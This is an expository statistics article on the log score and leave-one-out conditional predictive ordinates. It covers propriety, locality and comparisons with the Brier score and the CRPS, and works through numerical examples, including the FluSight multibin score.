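# Log predictive scores and leave-one-out conditional predictive ordinates as measures of forecast quality

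## Probability forecasts, fitted models and held-out data

A probability forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome instead of naming just one. Statisticians grade such forecasts with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and the actual outcome into a number. The log score, one of the oldest, is the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. The outcomes used for grading must have played no part in making the forecast, but an analyst who has fitted a model to all the available data has no such outcomes left. The conditional predictive ordinate (CPO) addresses this problem. It is the density that a Bayesian model gives to one observation after being fitted to all the others. Summing the logarithms of the CPOs over the data gives a score for the whole model.

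Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the log score to the British statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. In 1979, Seymour Geisser and William Eddy introduced the Bayesian form of grading a model by predicting each observation from the rest. Clayton, Geisser and Jennings (1982), in *A Comparison of Several Model Selection Procedures*, describe Geisser and Eddy's rule as deleting each observation in turn, computing its predictive density from those that remain, multiplying the densities together and choosing the model with the largest product. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the log CPOs.

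### Predictive densities

Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow a 0.7 chance of staying dry, 0.2 of rain and 0.1 of snow. This is a discrete forecast, a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If it rains, the log score is calculated from the 0.2.

A forecast of a continuous quantity gives each value a density rather than a probability, because any exact value has probability zero. For example, a forecast of a river's height at noon might be a normal distribution with mean 2 metres and standard deviation 0.1 metres. The area under the density curve between two heights is the probability that the river's height will be between them. The curve's peak is 1/(0.1 × √(2π)), or about 3.99.

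The peak density can be 3.99 per metre because a density is a probability per unit of measurement, and only areas under the curve cannot exceed 1. The centimetre of height around the peak has a probability of about 3.99 × 0.01 = 0.04. Any forecast that puts most of its probability in a range much narrower than one unit will have a density above 1 somewhere. In centimetres, the same forecast has a standard deviation of 10 and a peak density of only 0.04, but the probability of that central centimetre is still about 0.04. Vehtari (2020) warns in *Cross-validation FAQ* that rescaling continuous data changes the densities but not the probabilities, so densities for data on arbitrary scales are not comparable.

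The term predictive density covers both cases: the density a forecast gives to each possible outcome or, when the outcomes are discrete, the probability.

### From a prior to a prediction

Many predictive densities come out of a fitted statistical model. Such a model has parameters, unknown quantities written θ, and for each value of θ it gives a density p(y | θ) to the data y. Read as a function of θ with the data held fixed, this density is the likelihood. A Bayesian analysis also starts from a prior, p(θ), a distribution that describes what the analyst takes to be plausible about the parameters before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two. When the n observations are independent given the parameters, the result is

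p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y_1 | θ) × p(y_2 | θ) × … × p(y_n | θ),

where the sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the total probability 1". The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over the parameters after learning from the data. If all n observations went in, it is the full-data posterior. If one observation stayed out, it is a leave-one-out posterior, and a data set of n observations has n of those.

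The posterior concerns parameters, which nobody observes. To predict a new value ỹ, the model's density for ỹ has to be averaged over all the parameter values that remain plausible, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

This is the posterior predictive density. It is usually wider than the density at any single value of θ that fits the data well, because it accounts for uncertainty about θ as well as the scatter of observations around their mean.

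The integral can be worked out on paper only for simple models. For other models, software produces posterior draws, a long list of parameter values θ_1, …, θ_S in which the fraction of values in any region is about equal to that region's posterior probability. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates each draw by a random step from the one before. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, then approximate the integral by averaging p(ỹ | θ_s) over the S draws.

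### Five observations and two models

The data −1, 0, 0, 1 and 5 illustrate these definitions in an example small enough to check by hand. Their mean is 1, and the 5 is far from the other four values.

Model A treats the observations as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation 1. Its prior for μ is flat, giving every value equal density. A flat prior over the whole number line has no finite total, so it is not strictly a probability distribution, but the posterior is. Model B has no unknown parameters and assigns every observation a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

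With a flat prior, Model A's posterior is proportional to its likelihood, which is proportional to

exp(−½ [(−1 − μ)² + (0 − μ)² + (0 − μ)² + (1 − μ)² + (5 − μ)²]).

The terms in square brackets add up to 5μ² − 10μ + 27, which equals 5(μ − 1)² + 22. The 22 does not involve μ, so it can be absorbed into the constant. This leaves exp(−5(μ − 1)²/2), so Model A's full-data posterior for μ is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45.

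A new value is μ plus noise of variance 1. The noise is independent of the uncertainty about μ, so the variances add, and Model A's predictive distribution is normal with mean 1 and variance 1.2 (standard deviation about 1.10). The same variance can be obtained without a prior. Geisser (1975) notes in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* that, for normal data of variance 1, the difference between the mean of N observations and the next observation has variance 1 + 1/N, which is 1.2 when N = 5. Model B's predictive distribution is unchanged, with mean 0 and variance 1.

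### Why a model needs data it has not seen

Evaluating Model A by its predictive density at the five values used to fit it would overstate its forecast quality. Vehtari and colleagues explain that, in general, a fitted model's log score on its own data overestimates its log score on future data.

The excess arises because Model A is scored on observations that have already pulled its prediction towards themselves. The prediction centres on the mean of all five values, in which each value has a weight of one fifth. The 5 lies 4 units from this mean, but 5 units from the mean of the other four values, which is 0. The −1 lies 2 units from the mean of all five and 2.5 units from the mean of the other four. In general, removing a value from a sample of n multiplies its distance from the mean by n/(n − 1), which is 1.25 here.

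If the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1, the expected squared distance from the sample mean is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for a value in the sample of five and 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 for a new value, which was not used to calculate the mean. Model B's centre does not depend on the data, so its expected squared distance is the same for old and new values, whatever the true distribution is. Scoring models on the data used to fit them therefore biases the comparison in favour of the more flexible model.

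The cleanest remedy is a test set, which is data from the same source that the analyst keeps out of the fitting. Geisser describes the older practice of randomly splitting a sample into a "construction sample" for building the predictors and a "validation sample" for comparing them. He also mentions a version in which a client withholds some of the data and checks the statistician's predictions privately. He objects that splitting wastes information and works only when there are many observations. With five values, a test set of two would leave three for fitting, and the score would depend on two outcomes.

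Cross-validation uses the data more fully, because every observation is used for both fitting and scoring. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into K parts of about equal size, called folds, and fits the model K times, leaving out a different fold each time. Each observation is scored with the fit that left it out. Ten is a common choice for K. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the case K = n, in which every fold is a single observation. Refitting the model for each observation, often called brute force, is easy for Model A, but a model that takes an hour to fit to a thousand observations would need about a thousand hours of computing. Much of the work on CPOs has therefore aimed to get the same numbers from one fit.

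Cross-validation has a small bias in the opposite direction, because each fit uses fewer observations than the model that the analyst will use. For Model A, under the same supposition about the data, the expected squared distance of a left-out value from the mean of the other four is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, compared with 1.2 for a new value predicted from all five. The difference shrinks quickly as the number of observations grows. With 100 observations the two figures are 1.0101 and 1.0100, and even ten-fold cross-validation, which uses 90 observations for each fit, gives 1.0111. Vehtari and colleagues judge that with ten or more folds this bias is typically small compared with the variance of the estimate.

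### Two kinds of error

A cross-validation score can be wrong for two unrelated reasons, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

Monte Carlo error comes from computing with a finite number of random draws. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, identify it by running the computation again on the same data with a new random seed and seeing whether the estimate changes. For example, Model A's exact predictive density at a new value of 2 is 0.240. Suppose a computer instead estimated it from three posterior draws of μ, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5. The normal densities at 2 with these means are 0.150, 0.242 and 0.352, and their average is 0.248. A second run might produce 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, for an average of 0.206. The standard error of such an average is about 0.05 with three independent draws and about 0.0014 with 4,000, because it is inversely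 proportional to the square root of the number of draws. Successive draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo tend to resemble one another, so it usually takes more of them to reach the same accuracy. Brute-force computation also has this error, because every refit produces a finite number of draws.

Sampling uncertainty comes from having only these data. Cross-validation uses the observed data in place of future observations, and a different sample from the same source would have given a different score. If the last of the five values had been 1 instead of 5, Model A's posterior mean would have been 0.2 instead of 1, and every predictive density computed from it would have changed. More computation, such as taking a million posterior draws, would neither reveal nor reduce this uncertainty, which only more observations can reduce.

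The literature does not always use these terms consistently. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, use "Monte Carlo error" for the error from using a finite test set in place of all possible future data. By the definitions above, that is sampling uncertainty. The two are easy to separate for models A and B because all their predictive densities have exact formulas, so a score computed from them has no Monte Carlo error. Any remaining uncertainty about how either model would perform on new data from the same source comes from having only five observations.

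## The log score: definition, justification and weak points

The log score of a forecast with predictive density p is ln p(y), where y is the outcome. For discrete outcomes, the score is never above 0, and it equals 0 only if the forecast gave the outcome a probability of 1. Scores are in nats, and one forecast scores 1 nat higher than another when it gave the outcome about 2.72 times the density.

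Suppose Ann gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.9. If it rains, Ann scores ln 0.7 = −0.357 and Ben scores ln 0.9 = −0.105. If it stays dry, Ann scores ln 0.3 = −1.204 and Ben scores ln 0.1 = −2.303. Ben's bolder forecast scores 0.25 nats higher than Ann's if it rains and 1.10 nats lower if it stays dry.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

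ln p(y) = −½ ln(2π) − ln σ − (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term is always about −0.919. The second is larger for narrower forecasts, and the third lowers the score in proportion to the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The river forecast with mean 2 metres and standard deviation 0.1 metres scores 0.88 if the river reaches 2.1 metres and −3.12 if it reaches 2.3. A forecast with the same mean and twice the standard deviation scores 0.57 and −0.43 at those levels. The narrower forecast scores higher whenever the river is within about 13.6 centimetres of 2 metres.

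Much of the literature reverses the sign. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the score as −log p(y), so that lower is better, and remark that a rule with this orientation should be called a loss function. They also note that choosing a model's parameters to optimise the average log score on a data set is the same as maximum likelihood, the most widely used method of fitting distributions. Meteorologists call the reversed score "ignorance" and often use logarithms to base 2, which gives a score in bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

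### Strict propriety

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Under a proper rule, no forecast can score higher on average than the true distribution.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test, including the linear score, which is the density without the logarithm. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, an honest report scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of certain rain scores 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery show the same fault with densities. When the outcome comes from a standard normal distribution, the honest forecast has an expected linear score of 0.282, but a flat forecast over the range from −0.5 to 0.5 has one of 0.383, although 62% of outcomes fall outside that range.

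The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let p be the true probabilities and q the reported ones. The report earns Σ p(y) ln q(y) on average, and an honest report would earn Σ p(y) ln p(y). The expected loss from reporting q is the difference between them,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. To see that it cannot be negative, note that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) and summing over the outcomes that can happen gives

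−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y)[q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0.

The loss is zero only if equality holds throughout, so q(y) must equal p(y) for every outcome that can happen. Those probabilities add up to 1, so q assigns zero probability to all other outcomes, and q = p. If q assigns zero probability to an outcome that can happen, the divergence is infinite. For continuous outcomes, integrals replace the sums, and the argument holds whenever the honest report has a finite expected score. A loss of zero then means that the two densities can differ only on a set of outcomes with total probability zero.

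If the true chance of rain is 0.7, Ann's expected score is −0.611 and Ben's is −0.765. The gap of 0.154 nats is the divergence of Ben's forecast from the truth. Ann's forecast is perfect but still has an expected score below zero because the weather is uncertain. A perfect forecast's expected score is minus the Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. Any other forecast's expected score is lower by its divergence from the truth. The entropy term is the same for two forecasts of the same outcomes, so over a long run the difference between their average scores approaches the difference between their divergences. How long a run this takes depends on how far apart the forecasts are.

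Propriety concerns the expected score, but forecasters may care about something else. For example, someone paid according to the score may dislike risk and hedge. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* reports that in many situations a nonlinear attitude to reward distorts the log score less than the quadratic or spherical score.

### Locality and Bernardo's theorem

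Locality distinguishes the log score from the many other strictly proper rules. The score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome that occurred.

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that essentially no other rule is both proper and local. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery give, every such rule is

S(p, y) = a ln p(y) + f(y),

where a is a constant that is not negative and f does not depend on the forecast. The f(y) term adds the same amount to every forecaster's score, and a only sets the unit, so any strictly proper rule of this form ranks forecasts exactly as the log score does.

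The theorem requires the rule to be a sufficiently smooth function of the density. For discrete outcomes, it also requires more than two possible outcomes, as *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) specifies. With only two, the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, so every rule is local and the theorem rules none out.

With three outcomes, a little calculus is enough to prove a simple version. Suppose a rule pays f(x) to a forecast that gave probability x to whichever outcome occurred. If the true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, a report of q₁, q₂ and 1 − q₁ − q₂ earns on average

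p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(1 − q₁ − q₂).

Propriety requires the expected score to be highest at the true probabilities, so its derivative with respect to q₁ must be zero there. This gives p₁ f′(p₁) = p₃ f′(p₃). Since this must hold for any true probabilities, x f′(x) must be a constant a, and f(x) is a ln x plus a constant. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* credits this argument to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. It also proves that, for a rule that gives a higher score for a higher probability, the conclusion holds without assuming that f has a derivative.

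Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, loosen the definition of locality by letting the score depend on the derivatives of the density at the outcome as well as its value there. They find a large class of proper rules of this kind, which can be computed even when the forecaster knows the density only up to a constant factor.

Researchers disagree about whether a scoring rule should be local. Bernardo held that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that account for distance.

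McCutcheon defends locality with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails followed by a six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number, while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. The log score ties them, but the Brier score, the best-known alternative, puts Beatrice ahead, although the two differed only about a die that nobody rolled.

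A related advantage is that log scores add up consistently. The probability of two events is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so the log score for the pair is the sum of the two separate scores. McCutcheon shows that the Brier score lacks this property. For example, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding the Brier scores for the two cities puts the second forecaster ahead, but scoring the four possible combinations of weather as a single forecast puts the first ahead. By the log score, the second forecaster leads by 0.065 nats either way.

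### Comparison with the Brier score and the CRPS

The Brier score, from 1950, is minus the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the result, where the result counts as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works with cumulative probabilities. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than x, the CRPS is

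−∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least as large as the outcome y and 0 otherwise. For whole-number outcomes the integral becomes a sum. Both rules are proper, and with these signs higher is better for both.

Suppose three forecasters predict how many of the next four days will be wet, and all four days turn out dry. The first expected a weather front to either miss the region or stall over it. The second was unsure, and the third thought one wet day was most likely.

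| Forecast | Probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 wet days | Log score | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss or stall | 0.35, 0, 0, 0, 0.65 | **−1.05** | −0.85 | −1.69 |
| Unsure | 0.30, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175 | −1.20 | **−0.61** | −0.92 |
| One wet day | 0.25, 0.75, 0, 0, 0 | −1.39 | −1.13 | **−0.56** |

Each rule ranks a different forecast first. The log score depends only on the probability of no wet days, which was highest in the first forecast. The Brier score also penalises probability concentrated on a single wrong outcome, so the uncertain forecast does best. The CRPS treats expecting one wet day when there were none as a small mistake and expecting four as a large one.

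When every available forecast is imperfect, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, proper scoring rules can rank the forecasts differently even with unlimited data. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example in which outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and two forecasts are centred correctly, but one is too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the expected log scores are −1.74 and −2.23, so the wide forecast scores higher. The expected CRPS values are −0.66 and −0.61, so the narrow one scores higher. The true distribution would come first under either rule, but when it is not among the forecasts, the evaluator has to choose a rule that suits the purpose.

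### Objections and replies

If a forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, its log score is minus infinity, and the forecaster's average score stays at minus infinity however good the later forecasts are. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that this makes it an "unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible. McCutcheon answers that the penalty is fair, since anyone who really believed the probability was zero would accept any number of losing bets on the event. He adds that the penalty is easy to avoid. Even when an outcome given one chance in a trillion occurs, the penalty is only about 40 bits, or 28 nats.

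That reply applies to people who choose their probabilities deliberately, but zeros also arise by accident. A forecast made by counting outcomes in 100 simulations gives zero probability to any outcome that occurred in none of them. Forecasters can avoid such zeros by mixing in a small share of a uniform distribution. With 100 possible outcomes and a 1% share, no probability falls below 0.0001 and no score below −9.21, and the mixing lowers the score by at most about 0.01 nats. The score remains proper because the forecaster does this before the outcome is known and the scoring rule stays the same.

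Selten also complains that the log score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which nobody can judge well. If an event occurs, a forecast that gave it 10⁻¹⁰ scores 11.5 nats less than one that gave it 10⁻⁵. McCutcheon replies that such events are too rare for this to matter on average. If the true probability of a coin landing on its edge is 10⁻⁵, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ loses about 0.0001 nats per toss in expectation.

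The reply holds in expectation, but real evaluations use a limited number of outcomes. A forecaster who leads by 0.05 nats on average is 10 nats ahead after 200 forecasts, and one such event would erase the lead. The shape of a forecast's tails can therefore decide a comparison. A standard normal forecast scores −0.92 for an outcome of 0 and −13.42 for an outcome of 5. A Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, scores −0.98 and −5.93, which is 0.06 nats lower at 0 but 7.5 nats higher at 5. The CRPS is less sensitive to extreme outcomes because its penalty grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the forecast, while the log score of a normal forecast falls with the square of the distance. When the outcome moves from 5 to 10, the normal forecast's CRPS goes from −4.4 to −9.4 and its log score from −13.4 to −50.9.

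Selten also objected that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. Reporting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.25 lowers the expected log score by 0.131 nats, but reporting 0.25 when the true probability is 0.5 lowers it by 0.144. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), Selten derived the quadratic (Brier) score from four properties, one of which is that these two errors should be penalized equally. McCutcheon responds with an example of two forecasters and two independent events. Each forecaster makes one of the two errors on one event and gives the correct probability for the other. When the forecasters are scored on the four combinations of the two events, their expected Brier scores differ (−0.750 and −0.766 before subtracting a perfect forecast's expected score), so the symmetry fails when forecasts cover both events together.

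The remaining objection is that the log score gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. In the wet-days example, the forecaster who expected one wet day gets no benefit from being closer than the one who thought four likely. The objection is weaker for smooth densities, because a normal forecast centred near the outcome usually gives the outcome a high density. It matters most for forecasts that have several separate peaks or assign probabilities to many narrow categories.

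Du argues that the CRPS does not reliably reward near misses either, because for any given forecast it is highest when the outcome falls at the median, however little probability the forecast put there. In a simplified version of Du's example, forecast A spreads its probability evenly over two blocks, from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. Forecast B has the same shape shifted one unit to the right, so its blocks run from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. If the outcome is 0, A gave it a density of zero and B gave it 0.5, yet A gets the better CRPS, −0.42 against −0.54 for B. The CRPS may still be the better measure where the harm from an error grows with distance, but it rewards closeness to the forecast as a whole rather than probability placed near the outcome.

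### How FluSight altered the log score

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran influenza forecasting competitions called FluSight, in which teams submitted weekly probabilities for several features of the flu season. These included the week of its onset, the week of its peak and the percentage of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide. The organisers wanted to credit near misses. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, describes their solution, which was to add the probabilities of neighbouring bins to that of the observed one before taking the logarithm:

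ln(p(y − d) + … + p(y) + … + p(y + d)).

They set d to 1 for forecasts of weeks and to 5 for forecasts of illness percentages, and justified the change as a way to measure "accuracy of practical significance".

The altered score is improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5, with a probability of 1/3 each. An honest report scores ln(2/3) if the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and ln 1 = 0 if it comes in week 4, for an average of −0.270. A report that week 4 is certain scores 0 in all three cases, so it never scores lower than the honest report.

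Bracher explains this by averaging each bin's probability with those of its neighbours, which produces a blurred copy of the forecast. Apart from a constant, the multibin score is the ordinary log score of that blurred copy. Since the log score is strictly proper, forecasters do best when the blurred copy matches their beliefs, so they gain by reporting a sharper forecast than they believe. If a forecaster gives week 4 a probability of 1/3 and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/6 each, the best report puts half the probability on week 3, half on week 5 and none on week 4, the most likely week. This raises the expected multibin score to −0.462, from −0.637 for reporting the true beliefs.

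Bracher tested this on the national forecasts that a Los Alamos team had submitted for the 2016/17 season, sharpening them in this way without using the outcomes. The average score improved for all seven targets, for example from −0.30 to −0.19 for illness one week ahead and from −0.39 to −0.33 for the onset week. Some of the sharpened forecasts had many spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to health officials. Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score deliberately, but warns that teams who tune their models to a competition's score could do so without noticing.

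FluSight also replaced any score below −10 with −10, to avoid infinite penalties. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this also makes the score improper. A forecaster who gives a bin a probability below about 0.00012 can gain by reporting zero and moving that probability elsewhere, but the expected gain is less than 0.00005 nats per bin. Adding up neighbouring bins, as the multibin score does, was a much bigger problem. The competition used that score until its 2018/19 edition. According to *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), the CDC and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub later moved to the interval score, a proper rule that grades a forecast range on its width and on whether it contains the outcome.

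### Rescaling and the meaning of a score

Log scores for continuous outcomes depend on the unit of measurement because densities do. Switching from metres to centimetres divides the narrower river forecast's density by 100, so its score for an outcome of 2.1 metres falls by ln 100 = 4.605, from 0.884 to −3.721. The wider forecast's score falls by the same amount, from 0.566 to −4.040, so the difference between the two scores is 0.318 nats in either unit.

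The same holds for any smooth one-to-one transformation, such as turning wind speed into its cube, which is roughly proportional to wind power. If x* = φ(x), the density of x* is p(x)/|φ′(x)|, and so

ln p*(y*) = ln p(y) − ln|φ′(y)|.

The last term depends on the outcome but not on the forecast, so it cancels when one forecast's score is subtracted from another's. Du proves this and shows that the CRPS, by contrast, can reverse its ranking of two wind forecasts when they are scored on the cube of the speed instead of the speed itself. In Du's example, this happens whenever the speed is between 11.5 and about 11.9.

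A log score such as 0.884 therefore cannot show whether a forecast is good unless it is compared with the score of another forecast of the same outcome, in the same units. Discrete forecasts have no units, but their scores depend on how finely the forecaster divides the outcomes. Splitting every bin into two equally likely halves lowers every score by ln 2. Judging a single forecast in absolute terms requires other tools, such as calibration checks, which test whether events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time.

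The difference between two forecasts' log scores can be interpreted as a betting return. Suppose a gambler divides all her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to forecast p, and a bookmaker sets odds that would be fair if forecast q were true. When y occurs, her wealth is multiplied by p(y)/q(y), so the logarithm of her wealth changes in each round by the difference between the two log scores. If the gambler gives rain a probability of 0.7 and the bookmaker gives it 0.5, rain multiplies her wealth by 1.4 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.6.

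The comparison has to use the same outcomes for both forecasts, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Gneiting and Raftery note that a forecaster in a place with changeable weather may score lower than a less able one in a place with steady weather. Atmospheric scientists try to correct for this with skill scores, which divide a forecast's improvement over a simple reference by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Subtracting the reference's score without dividing keeps the rule proper, because the forecaster's report does not affect the amount subtracted.

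## Conditional predictive ordinates: each value and their sum

The conditional predictive ordinate (CPO) of observation i is

CPO_i = p(y_i | y_-i) = ∫ p(y_i | θ) p(θ | y_-i) dθ,

where y_-i stands for all the observations except y_i. An ordinate is the height of a curve, here the height of the leave-one-out predictive density at y_i. The logarithm of a CPO is therefore an ordinary log score, and the sum of these logarithms is the leave-one-out score:

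ln CPO_1 + ln CPO_2 + … + ln CPO_n.

Gelfand, Dey and Chang (1992), in *Model Determination Using Predictive Distributions With Implementation Via Sampling-Based Methods*, suggest calling the product of the CPOs a "pseudo-marginal likelihood". It is "pseudo" because each CPO conditions on all the other observations, while the marginal likelihood, the density of the whole data set, conditions each observation only on the earlier ones. The sum of the log CPOs is therefore called the log pseudo-marginal likelihood, or LPML. Vehtari and colleagues write it as elpd_loo, after the quantity it estimates.

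Gelfand and colleagues considered two other densities for checking y_i. The prior predictive density leaves out the other observations, which anyone making a real prediction would use. The posterior predictive density from the full data is partly based on y_i itself. The CPO avoids both problems because it uses every observation except y_i. It also exists under a flat prior like Model A's, as long as the leave-one-out posterior is a proper probability distribution.

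### The ordinates of the five observations

When one of the five values −1, 0, 0, 1 and 5 is left out, Model A's posterior for μ is normal, centred on the mean of the other four, with variance 1/4. The predictive variance is 1.25, so

ln CPO_i = −½ ln(2π × 1.25) − d_i²/2.5 = −1.031 − d_i²/2.5,

where d_i is the distance from y_i to the mean of the other four. Model B learns nothing from the data, so its log CPO is just its log density, −0.919 − y_i²/2.

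| Value | Mean of the other four | CPO, Model A | Log CPO, Model A | Log CPO, Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.0293 | −3.53 | −1.42 | −2.11 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.191 | −1.66 | −0.92 | −0.74 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.191 | −1.66 | −0.92 | −0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.357 | −1.03 | −1.42 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0000162 | −11.03 | −13.42 | 2.39 |
| Sum | | | **−18.90** | **−18.09** | −0.81 |

Model B leads by 0.81 nats. If the analyst had scored both models on the data used to fit them, Model A would have scored −14.22 and led by 3.88 nats, so leaving observations out reverses the ranking.

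The gap between a model's score on its own data and its leave-one-out score also estimates its effective number of parameters, a measure of how much the model adapts to the data. Model A has only one parameter, but its gap is 4.69. If the data came from a normal distribution with variance 1, the gap would average 0.94. The excess comes from the value 5, which the model predicts much better when that value is included in the data used to fit the model.

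Besides the product of the CPOs, Geisser and Eddy proposed a simpler criterion, which Clayton and colleagues also describe. For each observation, it uses the model's density at the parameter value that best fits the other observations, instead of averaging over a posterior. For Model A this gives forecasts with variance 1 instead of 1.25, and the sum falls from −18.90 to −21.78. The narrower forecasts lower the score most for the observation of 5.

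### Low ordinates as a check for outliers

Each CPO shows how well the model predicted one observation from the rest. The lowest CPO in the table is for the observation with value 5, for which Model A's prediction was near 0.

A low CPO can also result from a different observation. Model A gives the −1 a CPO of only 0.029 because the other four values include the 5, which raises their mean to 1.5. Without the 5, the −1 would have a CPO of 0.177, about six times as high. Outliers can also make one another harder to detect. If the data contained a second 5, each 5 would help to predict the other, and each would have a CPO about 29 times that of the single 5.

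No single cut-off for a low CPO works for all data. A CPO for continuous data is a density, so its value depends on the unit of measurement. It also depends on the spread of the forecast. If the forecast is normal with standard deviation 100, even an outcome exactly at its centre has a CPO of 0.004. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an outcome three standard deviations from the centre has a CPO of 0.044, which is 11 times as high.

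Gelfand and colleagues met this problem when they fitted two S-shaped growth curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to 15 measurements of the dry weight of onion plants at successive growing times. Under the logistic curve, most CPOs were between 0.01 and 0.04, but the CPO was 0.0028 at time 11 and 0.0006 at time 14, when the plants weighed 638 and the predicted weight was 709. Recording the weights in a unit ten times as large would multiply every CPO by ten, so the 0.0028 would become 0.028, a typical value in the original unit.

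Analysts therefore compare CPOs with one another or with a reference from the same forecast. They often plot the CPOs against the order of the data or an explanatory variable and look for isolated low points or a pattern. Gelfand and colleagues plotted their CPOs against growing time and found no systematic pattern for either curve. They also suggest dividing each CPO by the highest density of its forecast, which removes the unit. For Model A, this ratio is 1 for the value 1, 0.54 for each 0, 0.08 for the −1 and 0.000045 for the 5.

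Another unit-free measure is the probability that the leave-one-out forecast assigns to outcomes with a density no higher than that of the observed one. Under model A, this probability is 0.025 for the observation −1 and about 8 in a million for the observation 5. For the onion data, the logistic curve gives 0.0067 at time 14 and 0.021 at time 11. Gelfand and colleagues called both points troublesome but judged both curves adequate. In a discussion printed with their paper, Adrian Raftery asked what this judgement was based on and called for a standard for making it.

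Under a correct model, the 15 probabilities would be nearly independent and uniform. If they were exactly so, the chance that the smallest is 0.0067 or less would be about 10%, and the chance that at least two are 0.021 or less would be about 4%. The two onion measurements are therefore mildly surprising, while a value like the 5 would be extremely surprising in a data set of any ordinary size. Raftery advised using such checks to guide the search for a better model, and keeping the current model until a better one is available.

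Ratios of CPOs between models do not depend on the unit of measurement. Model A gave the 5 about 11 times the density that Model B did, but Model B gave the −1 about 8 times the density that Model A did. For the onions, the logistic curve's leave-one-out score was 1.69 nats higher than the Gompertz curve's, and the first three measurements contributed about 1.62 nats of that difference. The Gompertz curve predicted weights of 0.4, 5 and 30 at those times, but the plants weighed 16, 34 and 66. The total alone does not show that the comparison depends so heavily on the youngest plants.

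### What the sum estimates

The leave-one-out score estimates the expected log predictive density (elpd). Vehtari and colleagues define this as the total log score that the model, fitted to all n observations, would earn on average on a new data set of the same size:

elpd = Σ ∫ p_t(ỹ_i) ln p(ỹ_i | y) dỹ_i,

where p_t is the true distribution of the new data, which nobody knows.

Fitting to n − 1 observations makes the estimate slightly too low on average. If the data came from a normal distribution with variance 1, Model A's elpd would average −7.55 over data sets of five values, and its leave-one-out score would average −7.65. The total bias is 0.10 nats, and it falls to 0.005 nats with 100 observations. The leave-one-out score would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 nats across data sets of five, so the bias is a minor part of the error even in a sample this small.

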